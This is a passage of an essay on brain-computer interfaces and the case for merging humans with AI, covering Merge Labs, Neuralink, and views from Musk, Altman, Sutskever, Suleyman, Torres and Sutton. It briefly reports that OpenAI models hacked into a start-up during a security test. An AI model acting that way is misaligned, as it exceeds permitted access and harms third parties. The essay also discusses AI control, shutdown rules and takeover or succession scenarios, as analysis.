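$$\text{wavelength} = \frac{\text{speed of sound in tissue}}{\text{frequency}} \approx \frac{1{,}540 \text{ metres per second}}{15 \text{ million cycles per second}} \approx 0.1 \text{ millimetres}$$

Resolving details of 100 microns therefore requires a frequency of about 15 megahertz. High frequencies fade faster than low ones in tissue, and bone weakens them much more than soft tissue does. An early version of the device might have to sit under the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain, with only later versions placed outside the head. Tom's Hardware called the technology non-invasive, which is the goal, but the first product might not be.

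Ultrasound alone also reveals little about what a neuron is doing. Merge Labs wants to add what Norman calls "molecular reporters," proteins that would make a neuron's activity visible to ultrasound. Researchers already do something similar with light in animals, giving neurons a gene for a fluorescent protein and watching the cells glow, but light doesn't travel far through the brain. Shapiro said his laboratory had been developing the ultrasound version of these methods. Ultrasound works by echoes, so a reporter has to change an active neuron's echo enough for a detector some distance away to pick up the difference.

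The founders would not say how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory presumed that they would use gene therapy, in which a carrier takes genetic instructions into neurons, which then make the proteins themselves. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and one that did would be very expensive. It would also be hard to undo, because a user probably could not remove a gene from billions of cells.

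Sending signals into the brain would face the same delivery problem. Ultrasound can alter neurons' activity directly, but Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* suggested that Merge Labs might use sonogenetics, in which gene delivery first makes chosen cells respond to ultrasound. Sonogenetics could be far more selective than an electrode. But scientists would still have to learn what each pattern of activity means, which was Horgan's main objection to brain implants in 2017.

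The last step is decoding, where OpenAI comes in. In OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the company promised to work with Merge Labs on AI models for scientific research, and said that interfaces would benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" and cope with "limited and noisy signals." Such a system has to combine the signal with what it already expects the person to want. Suppose a woman takes the early train on nine trips out of ten. Today she wants the late one, and her brain signal is three times as likely if she wants the late train as if she wants the early one. The odds are then

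$$\frac{P(\text{late})}{P(\text{early})} = \frac{1}{9} \times 3 = \frac{1}{3}$$

The AI is 75 percent sure that she wants the early train, and if it acts on that guess, it will book the wrong ticket. The weaker the signal, the more such a system will do what people usually want instead of what they want now. Asking her to confirm would prevent the mistake, but the interface would lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

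Most of these technologies can't yet be used in an ordinary medical device. Blania admitted there was "still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work would probably take many years.

### Aleph and Bridge Neurotech

Two smaller companies are working on ultrasound interfaces that don't need gene therapy because they track the extra blood that active brain tissue draws in. The ultrasound scatters off red blood cells. Kernel's Flow helmet tracks the same extra blood with light.

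In June 2026, Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* presented a three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. Aleph's researchers infused microbubbles, tiny pockets of gas in fatty shells, into the person's blood for four minutes. Each bubble appears as a blob about one ultrasound wavelength wide, but if the bubbles are far enough apart, software can locate the centre of each blob much more precisely. Millions of these positions together trace the vessels. The company reports a resolution 100 times that of a comparable CT scan by volume, or between four and five times finer in each direction.

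This is useful for studying strokes, but it shows where the blood vessels are, not what the person is thinking. Aleph wants to do without the bubbles, although it acknowledges that the method for imaging details below the wavelength limit works only with them. Red blood cells also reflect much less sound than the bubbles do. The company hopes that machine learning will recover the weaker signal, because standard software keeps only about 0.1 percent of the data an ultrasound probe collects. Some of the discarded data must be useful, but nobody knows how much of it is noise. Aleph has published its software and data so that other researchers can investigate.

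Aleph says the physics would allow a million separate measurement points throughout the brain, compared with about a thousand for electrodes. But the brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each point would cover 86,000 of them on average. Neuralink's engineers, by contrast, meant neurons recorded one by one when they said in 2017 that a million neurons could change the world.

Bridge Neurotech announced $13.5 million in funding in October 2026 for a wearable device that would use AI to decode ultrasound images of brain activity. Its founder, Will Biederman, developed the chip that Neuralink used in its first implants and later co-founded Forest Neurotech, the non-profit that Aflalo and Norman also came from. He wrote that implanted interfaces had reached only about a hundred people, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*.

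Bridge was recruiting healthy adults in California for its first human study, in which the device would measure their brain activity while they did simple tasks. It was also accepting people with certain implants replacing part of the skull, presumably because ultrasound passes through those more easily than through bone. Comparing the two groups could show how much of the signal the skull blocks.

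Bridge and Aleph can test their ideas on people sooner because they don't have to alter anyone's neurons. But blood flow changes a second or more after the neurons fire. Although this delay matters little to a doctor examining a scan, it is a serious problem for someone trying to talk to a computer by thinking. The delay is the best argument for Merge Labs' far more difficult plan, since a protein inside the neuron might signal its activity more directly.

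### Why build it?

OpenAI justified its investment in Merge Labs by arguing that technology becomes more useful whenever people get "a more direct way to express intent." The same argument would justify building a better keyboard. Facebook had a similar reason for the typing project it later abandoned, and Merge Labs will also have to compete with speech input.

Merge Labs states a grander purpose, to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience." The word "agency" could hint at a worry about losing control to AI, but neither OpenAI nor the founders, in their interview with Core Memory, elaborated on it. Shapiro said he wanted greater bandwidth, as Musk did. Musk wanted it so that AI would not become a separate being with its own goals, whereas Shapiro wanted a technology that would benefit as many people as possible.

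Blania came closest to connecting the device with the arrival of AGI. He told Core Memory that if very capable AI is coming, people need a way to use it to be more imaginative and to understand things better. He called a device that helps with this "equally important as AGI itself" because it makes the technology meaningful to people. His concern resembles what Musk called the usefulness problem, that people would have nothing left to contribute, but Blania was talking about people's experience of a world with AGI, not their survival in it. To help people understand more, the device would also have to send signals that carry ideas into the brain, which is probably the hardest part to build.

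Norman argued that restoring lost abilities and adding new ones "live on a continuum," so technology for patients would eventually give other people new abilities. That may be true of reading brain signals, since healthy people have them too. It is more doubtful for improving the mind, given Roeder and colleagues' results with memory.

OpenAI did not mention alignment or human survival when it announced the investment, and the founders did not raise either subject with Core Memory. The older argument was still current. Hyperdimensional, for instance, says it is hard to imagine how humans will keep their "collective grasp on the world" without further breakthroughs, and expects faster fusion of people and machines to be one of them. According to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), many in Silicon Valley expect AI to become so advanced that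 people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled," to augment their brains to take advantage of it. That sounds more like pressure to keep up with other users than protection from AI.

The founders' stated reasons for merging people with AI through Merge Labs' device are closest to Licklider's in 1960. He wanted people and computers to think together because they would think better that way. He expected the partnership to be temporary, though, and the founders haven't explained why theirs would last. They don't present merging as a solution, a hedge or a form of succession.

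The device would also be a poor hedge, because it would probably come too late. Altman said in July 2026 that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Merge Labs was then six months old and expected its research to take many years. If superintelligence is as close as Altman's remark suggests and the research takes that long, people will have to manage the first superintelligence without the interface.

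Altman may have stopped believing his 2017 argument. By 2025 he was describing AI as a tool, which needs a good interface rather than a merger to prevent a war. This explanation fits both his essay and the promise of a ChatGPT that answers people's thoughts. But the company's wording is weaker evidence of what Altman believes than the essay, which he wrote before the company launched. A start-up that needs patients, investors and permission to test gene therapies would have good reasons to avoid talk of enslavement even if its founders feared it.

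### OpenAI's money and Altman's role

OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had co-founded. Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, called the investment "circular." The Wall Street Journal included it among Altman's attempts to use OpenAI's resources to back rivals of Musk's companies, according to a summary in Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*. Altman's spokesman replied that Altman sits on Merge Labs' board but owns no shares in the company. OpenAI had said in January that Altman was a co-founder "in a personal capacity."

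If Altman has no shares, he doesn't profit directly when OpenAI's money raises the company's value. This is a good answer to the most obvious suspicion, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have chosen the company if somebody else had founded it. Altman had been looking for such a device for years, and even without shares he could gain a great deal if it were built, including an advantage over Musk. Blania and Herbig were also his partners in another business.

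Altman's outside investments were among the reasons OpenAI's board briefly removed him in 2023. After he returned, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. In its announcement about Merge Labs, the company didn't say who had approved the investment or whether Altman took part in the decision.

Altman's dealings with Helion, a nuclear fusion company, show why that matters. He owns about a third of Helion and proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in it. OpenAI declined, so it can refuse him. He testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. Asked what this meant, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms," according to GeekWire. Such a recusal still allows a chief executive to suggest a deal to his own staff, who may find it hard to tell him that it is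 bad.

The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May to ask for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee that reviews such conflicts. It wanted to know whether money from non-profits was inflating the value of companies in which the non-profits' executives hold a stake. The letter cited Helion but not Merge Labs. If Altman owns no shares in Merge Labs, this concern would not apply there.

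Future users of the interface would face a different conflict of interest, because OpenAI would help interpret their thoughts and also sells the chatbot that would answer them. According to Axios, Altman told reporters at the August 2025 dinner that some AI companies would design their products to hold people's attention, which he called "really bad," and promised that OpenAI would not.

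## What Musk and other leaders said and built, 2025 and 2026

When Merge Labs launched in January 2026, Neuralink had been putting implants into patients for two years. Musk had hoped to be much further along. In April 2017 he expected people with no disability to be using brain interfaces in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027, and he didn't want superintelligence to arrive too long before the interfaces.

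The deadline for that forecast is still a few months away, but Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, expects to miss it. In 2025 he told a conference in Seoul that "someone who's otherwise healthy" would get a Neuralink in about three to four years, according to *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, a Current Affairs article hostile to the project. That would be 2028 or 2029, and Seo was talking about only one person.

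| What Musk expected | When he expected it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First human trials | By the end of 2020 | Neuralink's first implant was in January 2024 |
| A product on the market for severe brain injuries | About 2021 | Nothing on sale; regulators allowed a late-stage trial in November 2026 |
| Use by people with no disability | 2025 to 2027 | Trial patients only |

Some healthy workers already wear headbands that read their brain waves to detect fatigue, which could be counted in favor of the last forecast. But these headbands don't connect anyone to an AI, which was the reason Musk wanted the interface.

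### Noland Arbaugh's implant

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016. For eight years he used a computer by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. On 28 January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix, Arizona, removed a circle of bone from his skull, and Neuralink's robot sewed fine threads lined with electrodes into his motor cortex. The threads are attached to a coin-sized device that wirelessly sends signals from his brain to a computer. Arbaugh moves the cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. He can now send messages, play chess and play video games, which he greatly enjoys.

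In "The Merge," a profile of Arbaugh for *LIFE* magazine, Ashlee Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain." This overstates what the implant does. It reads the movements Arbaugh intends, as the BrainGate implants did for their users in 2004, and he still uses a chatbot through a screen, as other people do.

In the weeks after the operation, a number of the threads pulled back out of the brain, as Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* reports. Current Affairs puts the loss at roughly 85 percent. Neuralink changed the software to make better use of the remaining signals. By the 133rd day after surgery, with about 15 percent of the electrodes active, Arbaugh had reached 9.51 bits per second, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*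 The best of the three patients in the 2017 study by Pandarinath and colleagues had reached 3.7. In Neuralink's second patient, 39 percent of the electrodes worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

This is a wonderful result for Arbaugh. Able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), so he had more or less caught up with them. But a healthy person would be having brain surgery to get about the same control that a mouse already gives them.

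The figure also looks larger than it is beside the four bits per second of an ordinary typist, because it counts choices among equally likely targets and not predictable English. Suppose Arbaugh kept up the same rate on an on-screen keyboard with 30 keys, where each correct choice counts for log₂ 29, or about 4.9 bits:

$$\frac{9.51 \text{ bits per second}}{4.9 \text{ bits per key}} \approx 2 \text{ keys per second} \approx 20 \text{ words per minute}$$

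Measured the same way as the typist's output, that is two bits per second, half the typist's rate. The man with ALS in the 2026 home study, whose implant came from another research programme, reached between five and six bits per second. Musk said in 2024 that Neuralink would beat the record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come," and his argument for merging depends on it doing so.

The hardware hasn't broken away from the slow trend that Stevenson and Kording found either. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, which is one doubling since 2017 and still about ten doublings short of the million that Neuralink's engineers wanted. The comparison is rough because an electrode may pick up several neurons or none.

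### Thirty patients and a great many agents

Press counts of Neuralink's patients differ, mostly because they date from different months. Current Affairs gives 12 people as of September 2025. A London hospital then operated on seven more between October and December, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Tesla North reported 21 in January 2026. Neuralink's own latest count is "30+ participants," from an announcement of 25 November 2026 that Silverman quotes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The increase from 21 to 30+ in ten months is modest, given that Musk had promised "high-volume production" for 2026.

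According to the same announcement, the Food and Drug Administration had allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or when the trial would end. Even a successful trial would not automatically put the implant on the market.

Musk's plan to prevent a monopoly required an implant for everyone who wanted one. If the number of people with implants doubled every year, it would take about 25 years to grow from thirty to a billion.

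AI kept improving, and by late 2026 it often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day and was settling famous open problems in mathematics. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had hacked into a start-up during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

Musk predicted in 2017 that AI would "go by itself" because people are too slow to talk to, and AI agents do now work for hours without instructions. But slow typing is only a small part of the reason. Customers want agents because they don't want to give instructions, and someone who has handed over a day's work to free up time for something else would have little use for a faster way to supervise it.

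### What Musk said in 2026

In January, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that Musk was increasing production at Neuralink as part of an effort to help people keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry. This is her paraphrase, but it matches what he had been saying since 2017. The effort is a hedge, because keeping pace with such a system would be better than falling behind it but would not stop it from going awry.

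By July Musk was giving a different kind of answer, telling Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, that he still worried about AI and robots but that his "philosophical conclusion" had moved from fear to optimism. He said every path seemed to lead to faster AI, and a person could be sad about it or "join the club." *The News International*'s account of the interview doesn't mention Neuralink.

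Zhao Ying gives a fuller account in Chinese in Wallstreetcn's *马斯克最新访谈*. Musk expected AI to exceed human intelligence in about five years and thought people were unlikely to still be in control in ten. He compared humans to chimpanzees, as he had in 2018. Minton Beddoes asked whether he still put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and he didn't dispute it. When she asked whether he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding, he said he would, and that all anyone can do is make the bad outcome less likely.

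The comparison overlooks that most people exposed to the risk from AI have had no say in it, unlike someone who chooses to board a risky rocket.

To reduce the risk, Musk proposed that the leading AI companies meet every week or two to discuss safety and inspect one another's models. He thought government officials lacked the technical background to judge whether a model was fit to release, while competitors would have both the knowledge and a motive to find faults. Competitors would also have a motive to delay a rival's launch, but the idea is practical, because it needs no new science and the companies could start almost immediately.

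Musk still believed, as he had in 2017, that nobody can stop AI. In 2017 that belief led him to implants, and in July 2026 it led him to join the race and hope to influence it. He may still believe that people need implants, since one interview about many subjects isn't enough evidence that he has given up the idea. But the reading of Neuralink as a hedge fits him better as of 2026 than it ever did, because he called human control in ten years unlikely, and he wouldn't have said that if he thought Neuralink would solve the control problem.

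### Sutskever's reluctant proposal

Ilya Sutskever, who had said in 2023 that he might become part AI, left OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he made an argument for merging, which he introduced by saying he didn't like it.

Sutskever's argument assumes success at the hardest part, which is making the first very powerful systems care about "sentient life," meaning all beings that can feel. He suspected that such an AI might be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient too and might model others with the same machinery it uses to model itself. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs, eventually trillions of them, so humans would be a very small part of what the AI cared about. Sutskever agreed that sentience might not be the best criterion.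 He added that capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it.

Sutskever worried about what would happen even if this worked and everyone had an obedient AI and a high income. Each person's AI would earn money for them, argue for their interests in politics, and send a short report, to which the person would reply, "Great, keep it up." Nothing would have gone wrong yet, but the person would no longer take part in anything, and political arrangements don't last forever. Sutskever called this "a precarious place to be in."

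His solution was for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++." They would then understand everything the AI understood, and so would be fully involved in any situation the AI was in.

Sutskever called this "the answer to the equilibrium," which meets the test for presenting merger as a solution, but it addresses only a narrow danger. It is meant to keep people from becoming spectators after somebody else has solved alignment, not to make a hostile AI friendly. It at least avoids the circularity Shulman complained of, since Sutskever doesn't rely on the implant to align the AI.

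Sutskever's person would need the power to overrule the AI, as well as enough understanding to know when to do it. An airline passenger who suddenly knew everything the pilot knew could object to the route with much better reasons, but that would help only if the crew had to listen to her.

The plus signs also stand in for a great deal of science that doesn't exist yet, since Neuralink's present implant only reads intended movements. Seo's nearer-term plan is to let people talk to a chatbot by imagining speech and hear the reply through their earphones. That might be very convenient, but the reply would still arrive at the speed of speech, and the listener, much like the person who reads the short report, would still have to trust that the AI was right.

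Patel then wondered whether the cortex's service to older and simpler drives counts as successful alignment, a question that bears directly on Musk's old comparison with the limbic system. Sutskever found this mysterious. A taste for food that smells good is easy to explain, because the genome can connect a smell sensor to a reward, but there is no sensor for good standing with the neighbours. He had considered whether evolution marks a fixed place in the cortex and makes people care about whatever happens there. He rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

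The example Musk relied on is real, but Sutskever knew of no good hypothesis for how it works. Engineers can't copy it into an AI layer until somebody finds one.

### Phoenix and the swallowed bacterium

D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, made the case for merging humans with AI in a talk to a general audience at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2026. He told listeners that a co-worker would get an implant before they did, and that they would hold out for a while, as they had with smartphones, but "eventually, you won't" (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

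Phoenix based his argument on biology, according to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a summary of the talk. About two billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria filled the world with oxygen and caused a mass extinction. Some cells survived by merging, and one partner became the mitochondrion, which supplies complex cells with energy. Biologists call events like this major transitions, in which separate things stop competing and form a new whole, as cells later did in bodies. Phoenix thinks humans and AI are next. He argues that a separate AI will keep getting smarter and cheaper until it replaces people, and that the alternative is to absorb it. TED sums up his advice as "eat the AI" in *Why humans should merge with AI*.

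Mitochondria are a better analogy than house cats because they actually merged with another organism. But the reason that merger lasted counts against his plan. A mitochondrion can't live outside its cell and reproduces only when the cell does, so what is good for one is nearly always good for the other. An AI in a data centre, like the AI layer Musk described in 2017, doesn't depend on its user in this way.

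Phoenix also assumes that people will be the host that absorbs AI. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and now produces energy for the cell that absorbed it. If AI is far more capable than people, people might instead become the useful component inside AI.

Phoenix did not claim that the merger was sure to succeed. *Reporting back from TED 2026* (Benson, 2026) records his remark that "mergers that succeed leave descendants" and failed ones leave fossils. He hopes that his two daughters will be among the descendants. He also compared people who forget that they belong to a larger whole to cancer cells, and said the merger would fail unless humanity held together. He therefore offers merging as a way to end the threat of replacement, but on the very large condition that it succeeds. A successful merger would also be a kind of succession, in Vinge's mild form.

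### Wang's children and Ball's thousand employees

Olson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something similar is ready. A child born now could get an implant later, so waiting makes sense only if getting one early matters a great deal. Young brains do adapt more easily than old ones, but Neuralink has so far operated on people who had a great deal to gain, and regulators would be very unlikely to approve an implant for a healthy infant, who can't consent. As a private hedge, Wang's plan might improve his children's prospects in a world with superintelligence, but it wouldn't change the superintelligence itself.

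The policy writer Dean Ball was more concerned with society as a whole. His Hyperdimensional essay dates from about January 2024, earlier than the other statements here. Ball expected everyone to have a personal AI assistant, then the equivalent of a company of ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. These systems would interact in ways nobody could follow in detail. He thought augmenting the brain was probably the only way to keep up, even if no AI ever became hostile to people.

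Ball had in mind devices worn outside the head, such as earphones. Electrodes on the scalp pick up only a crude signal, but AI is good at extracting meaning from crude signals. Such a system might turn a half-formed idea into an instruction better than the wearer could. It might also learn tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't put into words.

A person in charge of a thousand AI workers might do better to have them audited than to merge with them. Chief executives already run companies of that size without reading their employees' minds, and when they stay in control, they do so through managers, accounts and the threat of dismissal. Ball partly allowed for this when he wrote that people might need only a breakthrough in user interface design. He also wrote that "we have no idea" whether any of these technologies would let humans keep pace, so his case is a hedge.

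He distrusted early regulation and wanted officials to learn more before they wrote rules. Yet he also wanted strong legal protection for data about what goes on in a person's mind, and asked what a subpoena would mean once such data existed. He worried most about whether people could refuse to merge. He doubted that markets alone would protect that choice, which implies that governments would need to help protect it, despite his reluctance to involve them.

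### Suleyman's case for human control

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took the opposite approach in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay published in November 2025. He called for very advanced AI that always works in the service of people and stays within limits, instead of a highly autonomous system. People would not need to keep up with such an AI, because its developers are supposed to build it so that it never becomes their rival.

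In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down. If it can't complete a task within the rules, it must fail the task rather than work around them. This last rule addresses a problem that OpenAI's models had shown during their security test two months earlier.

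Suleyman and Sutskever disagree about AI consciousness. Sutskever expects AI to be sentient and hopes to make use of that. Suleyman argues that AIs are not conscious, so on his view a person who teams up with one has no conscious partner. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he considers it "very dangerous" to protect AIs' welfare, because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

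None of the three readings fits Suleyman, and merging would make Microsoft's code harder to apply. The code depends on a person being able to stop the machine without losing anything else. If someone did most of their thinking with an AI layer, as Kurzweil expects people to by the late 2030s, ordering the model shut down would also shut down much of their own mind.

Musk would probably reply that people can't keep control of a machine far cleverer than they are. Suleyman would have to answer that nobody should build a machine they can't control, and that approach will work only if companies give up some capability when control requires it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft code to train anything, and planned to revise it first and use the new version to guide its models from 2027.

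## Is merger a gentler name for replacement?

D. Scott Phoenix told his TED audience that successful mergers leave descendants. Some critics reply that such descendants would have replaced present-day humans, and that "merger" is only a more comfortable word for replacement. The philosopher Émile Torres has made this argument most forcefully, in two 2026 essays aimed mostly at Sam Altman.

### Torres's argument

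Torres starts from the lines in Altman's 2017 essay about people designing their own descendants. In Truthdig, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Altman sees two possible futures. Either humans build superintelligence and die out, or they merge with it.
2. Merging means that humans and AI become one kind of being. An AI can't become a biological human, so the humans have to become digital.
3. Digital people would be a different species from *Homo sapiens*.
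4. Humanity therefore goes extinct in both futures.

Torres calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist," meaning someone who thinks humanity should die out and leave some kind of posthuman in its place. In The Nation, Torres writes that uploaded people would have no bodies, would never age, and could share memories so easily that they would eventually blend into one hive mind.

It is hard to deny that such beings would be a new species, but Torres's claim that merging requires people to become digital is much weaker. Altman said that electrodes or friendship with a chatbot could also produce a merge, and he called uploading the "full-on-crazy version." Torres denies that befriending a chatbot is a true merge, yet counts students who let chatbots think for them as merging in a small way. Those students are still *Homo sapiens*, so if they are merging, a merge need not end the species. If they aren't,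 their reliance on chatbots is not evidence that the merge has begun.

Truthdig also says Altman believes superintelligence will enslave anyone who declines to merge. His remark about enslavement described a future without any merge, and he thought people might be the ones to enslave the AI. In 2025 he expected many people to go on living much as before while others plugged in. He may be wrong that the two groups could live side by side, but he wasn't predicting the end of the species.

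The word "extinction" is also a problem because it covers two very different outcomes. If everyone on Earth chose to upload and uploading preserved them, the species would disappear without anyone dying. If uploading only makes copies, as Schneider argued, everyone would die and a population of imitations would carry on. Most people would think the second outcome far worse. Altman's essay can fairly be criticized for not discussing the difference.

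Torres's newest evidence is a remark Altman made to The New Yorker in 2026. Altman said that winning would mean "people crazy uplevel" and an "insane sci-fi future" comes true for everyone. Torres takes him to mean a world of disembodied minds. Altman may mean that, but his words would fit longer lives and smarter assistants just as well.

### Altman's place on Nectome's waiting list

MIT Technology Review's March 2018 article *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* offers better evidence that Altman takes uploading seriously. It described the brain-preservation company Nectome, whose staff would anaesthetise terminally ill customers, connect them to a heart-lung machine and pump embalming chemicals into their neck arteries while they were still alive. The chemicals would preserve the brain's connections, in the hope that scientists could one day scan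 them and run the person as a simulation.

Altman was one of 25 people who had each paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he said.

Torres concludes that Altman is already taking steps to become an AI, but the deposit was a small step for a wealthy investor. Altman was also president of Y Combinator at the time, which had invested in Nectome. Nectome had no service to sell. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its contract with the company within weeks. A year later, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance*, Nectome co-founder Robert McIntyre said that the people on the list were "early supporters" of his research and that nobody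 had promised them anything.

Even if the procedure worked, it wouldn't replace anyone, because the customers would be dying anyway. McIntyre told MIT Technology Review that a simulation is "close enough that it's worth something." That may be a reasonable standard for a dying person whose only alternative is death, but it would be a terrible reason for healthy people to give up their bodies. Altman's deposit doesn't show that he wants them to.

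### "Not entities to replace them"

On 1 May 2026, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people," and "not entities to replace them." Torres thinks the post was meant to calm people and contradicts what Altman had said for years about humanity's future.

The two statements may be about different things. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, Altman was writing about employment. He added that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term, because people would find more fulfilling work. Someone can believe that and still expect to live in the cloud, so we can infer little from the post about whether he expects the species to last.

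In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing for OpenAI that AI should not replace "human judgment about what matters" and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. This bears on Torres's charge, because people whose judgment still directs events have kept an important part of what replacement would take away. But OpenAI is describing its own plans, and Altman has strong commercial reasons to say this. The statement also does not retract his older remarks about uploading.

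### Two men said to welcome successors

Larry Page, co-founder of Google, is the best-known example of a technology leader who supposedly doesn't mind if AI replaces people. The story comes from Elon Musk, who testified about it on 28 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk said that when he called this insane, Page called him a "speciesist," someone who puts humans ahead of AI that might be sentient.

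This is only Musk's account of a private conversation in 2015. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told." It suited his case against OpenAI, in which he presented himself as the founder who had cared about its mission. Page may have been joking or put it differently.

In the same testimony, Musk described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis," according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. As recently as April 2026, he connected the implant with safety and presented symbiosis as a way to keep humans in the future that Page was supposedly willing to give to machines.

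There is no need to rely on anyone else's account of Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award, the highest award in computing, in 2025. That September he gave Patel a four-part argument:

1. Nobody governs the whole world, and people don't agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
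4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable." Musk and Altman offered merging as the alternative to being replaced, but for Sutton it is one way replacement could happen. Sutton, who supports succession, agrees with Torres on this point.

Sutton's argument doesn't quite establish that succession is inevitable. The absence of a world government makes it hard to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but countries with no common government have kept most of the world from building nuclear weapons. The argument also doesn't show that succession would be good, and Sutton acknowledged that some outcomes would be bad. He still encouraged people to think of AIs as offspring and be proud of them. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he called for people to embrace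 AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" (Sutton, 2026).

Patel objected that belonging to the family isn't enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would hand them the future for that reason. He thought people should at least try to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, but he suggested one principle: change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people."

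That principle is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. A person can turn down an implant, but if the most intelligent beings will inevitably get the resources and power, anyone who does so will live in a world that others control, without having been consulted. Sutton was blunter with The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that appears in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA."

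### Musk and the bootloader

Musk sounds closer to Sutton than he used to. In 2014 he hoped that people were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. On 2 April 2025, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence," without saying what he hoped. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) presents the post as worrying.

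Arena's essayist wondered whether Musk had given up, and then defended the idea of humans as a bootloader for superintelligence. The essayist compared this role to that of immigrants, who leave their old cultures behind to give their children a better life, and early scientists, who worked for generations they would never meet. Building superintelligence, on this view, might be the purpose of human existence. But the immigrants' children were people, and their parents could usually get to know them. The essayist imagines aliens visiting in 10,000 years and finding only machines, and immigrants would probably not have left home if they had expected machines to replace their descendants.

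Musk had made a related prediction at a 2024 conference of the Milken Institute, an American think tank. He said that biological intelligence would eventually make up less than 1 percent of all intelligence, and that it could serve as a "backstop" (Dukakis Institute). His reason, according to Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, was that circuit boards don't do well outdoors.

The percentage is less alarming than it sounds. If digital intelligence grew to a thousand times the human total, eight billion people could be alive and flourishing and still make up only a tenth of a percent of all intelligence. Calling people a "backstop" is harder to excuse, because it means valuing them as a backup for the machines.

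Still, someone can predict an outcome without wanting it. Hetzner's *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (2025) reports that Musk said in July 2025 he would want to be around to see AI's arrival even if it turned out badly. That sounds more like resignation or curiosity than approval. In another conversation, excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*, he said that people are effectively the bootloader for AI and called merging with it the best-case scenario. There he described replacement openly and offered merging as the way to avoid it.

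### Does the word make replacement easier to accept?

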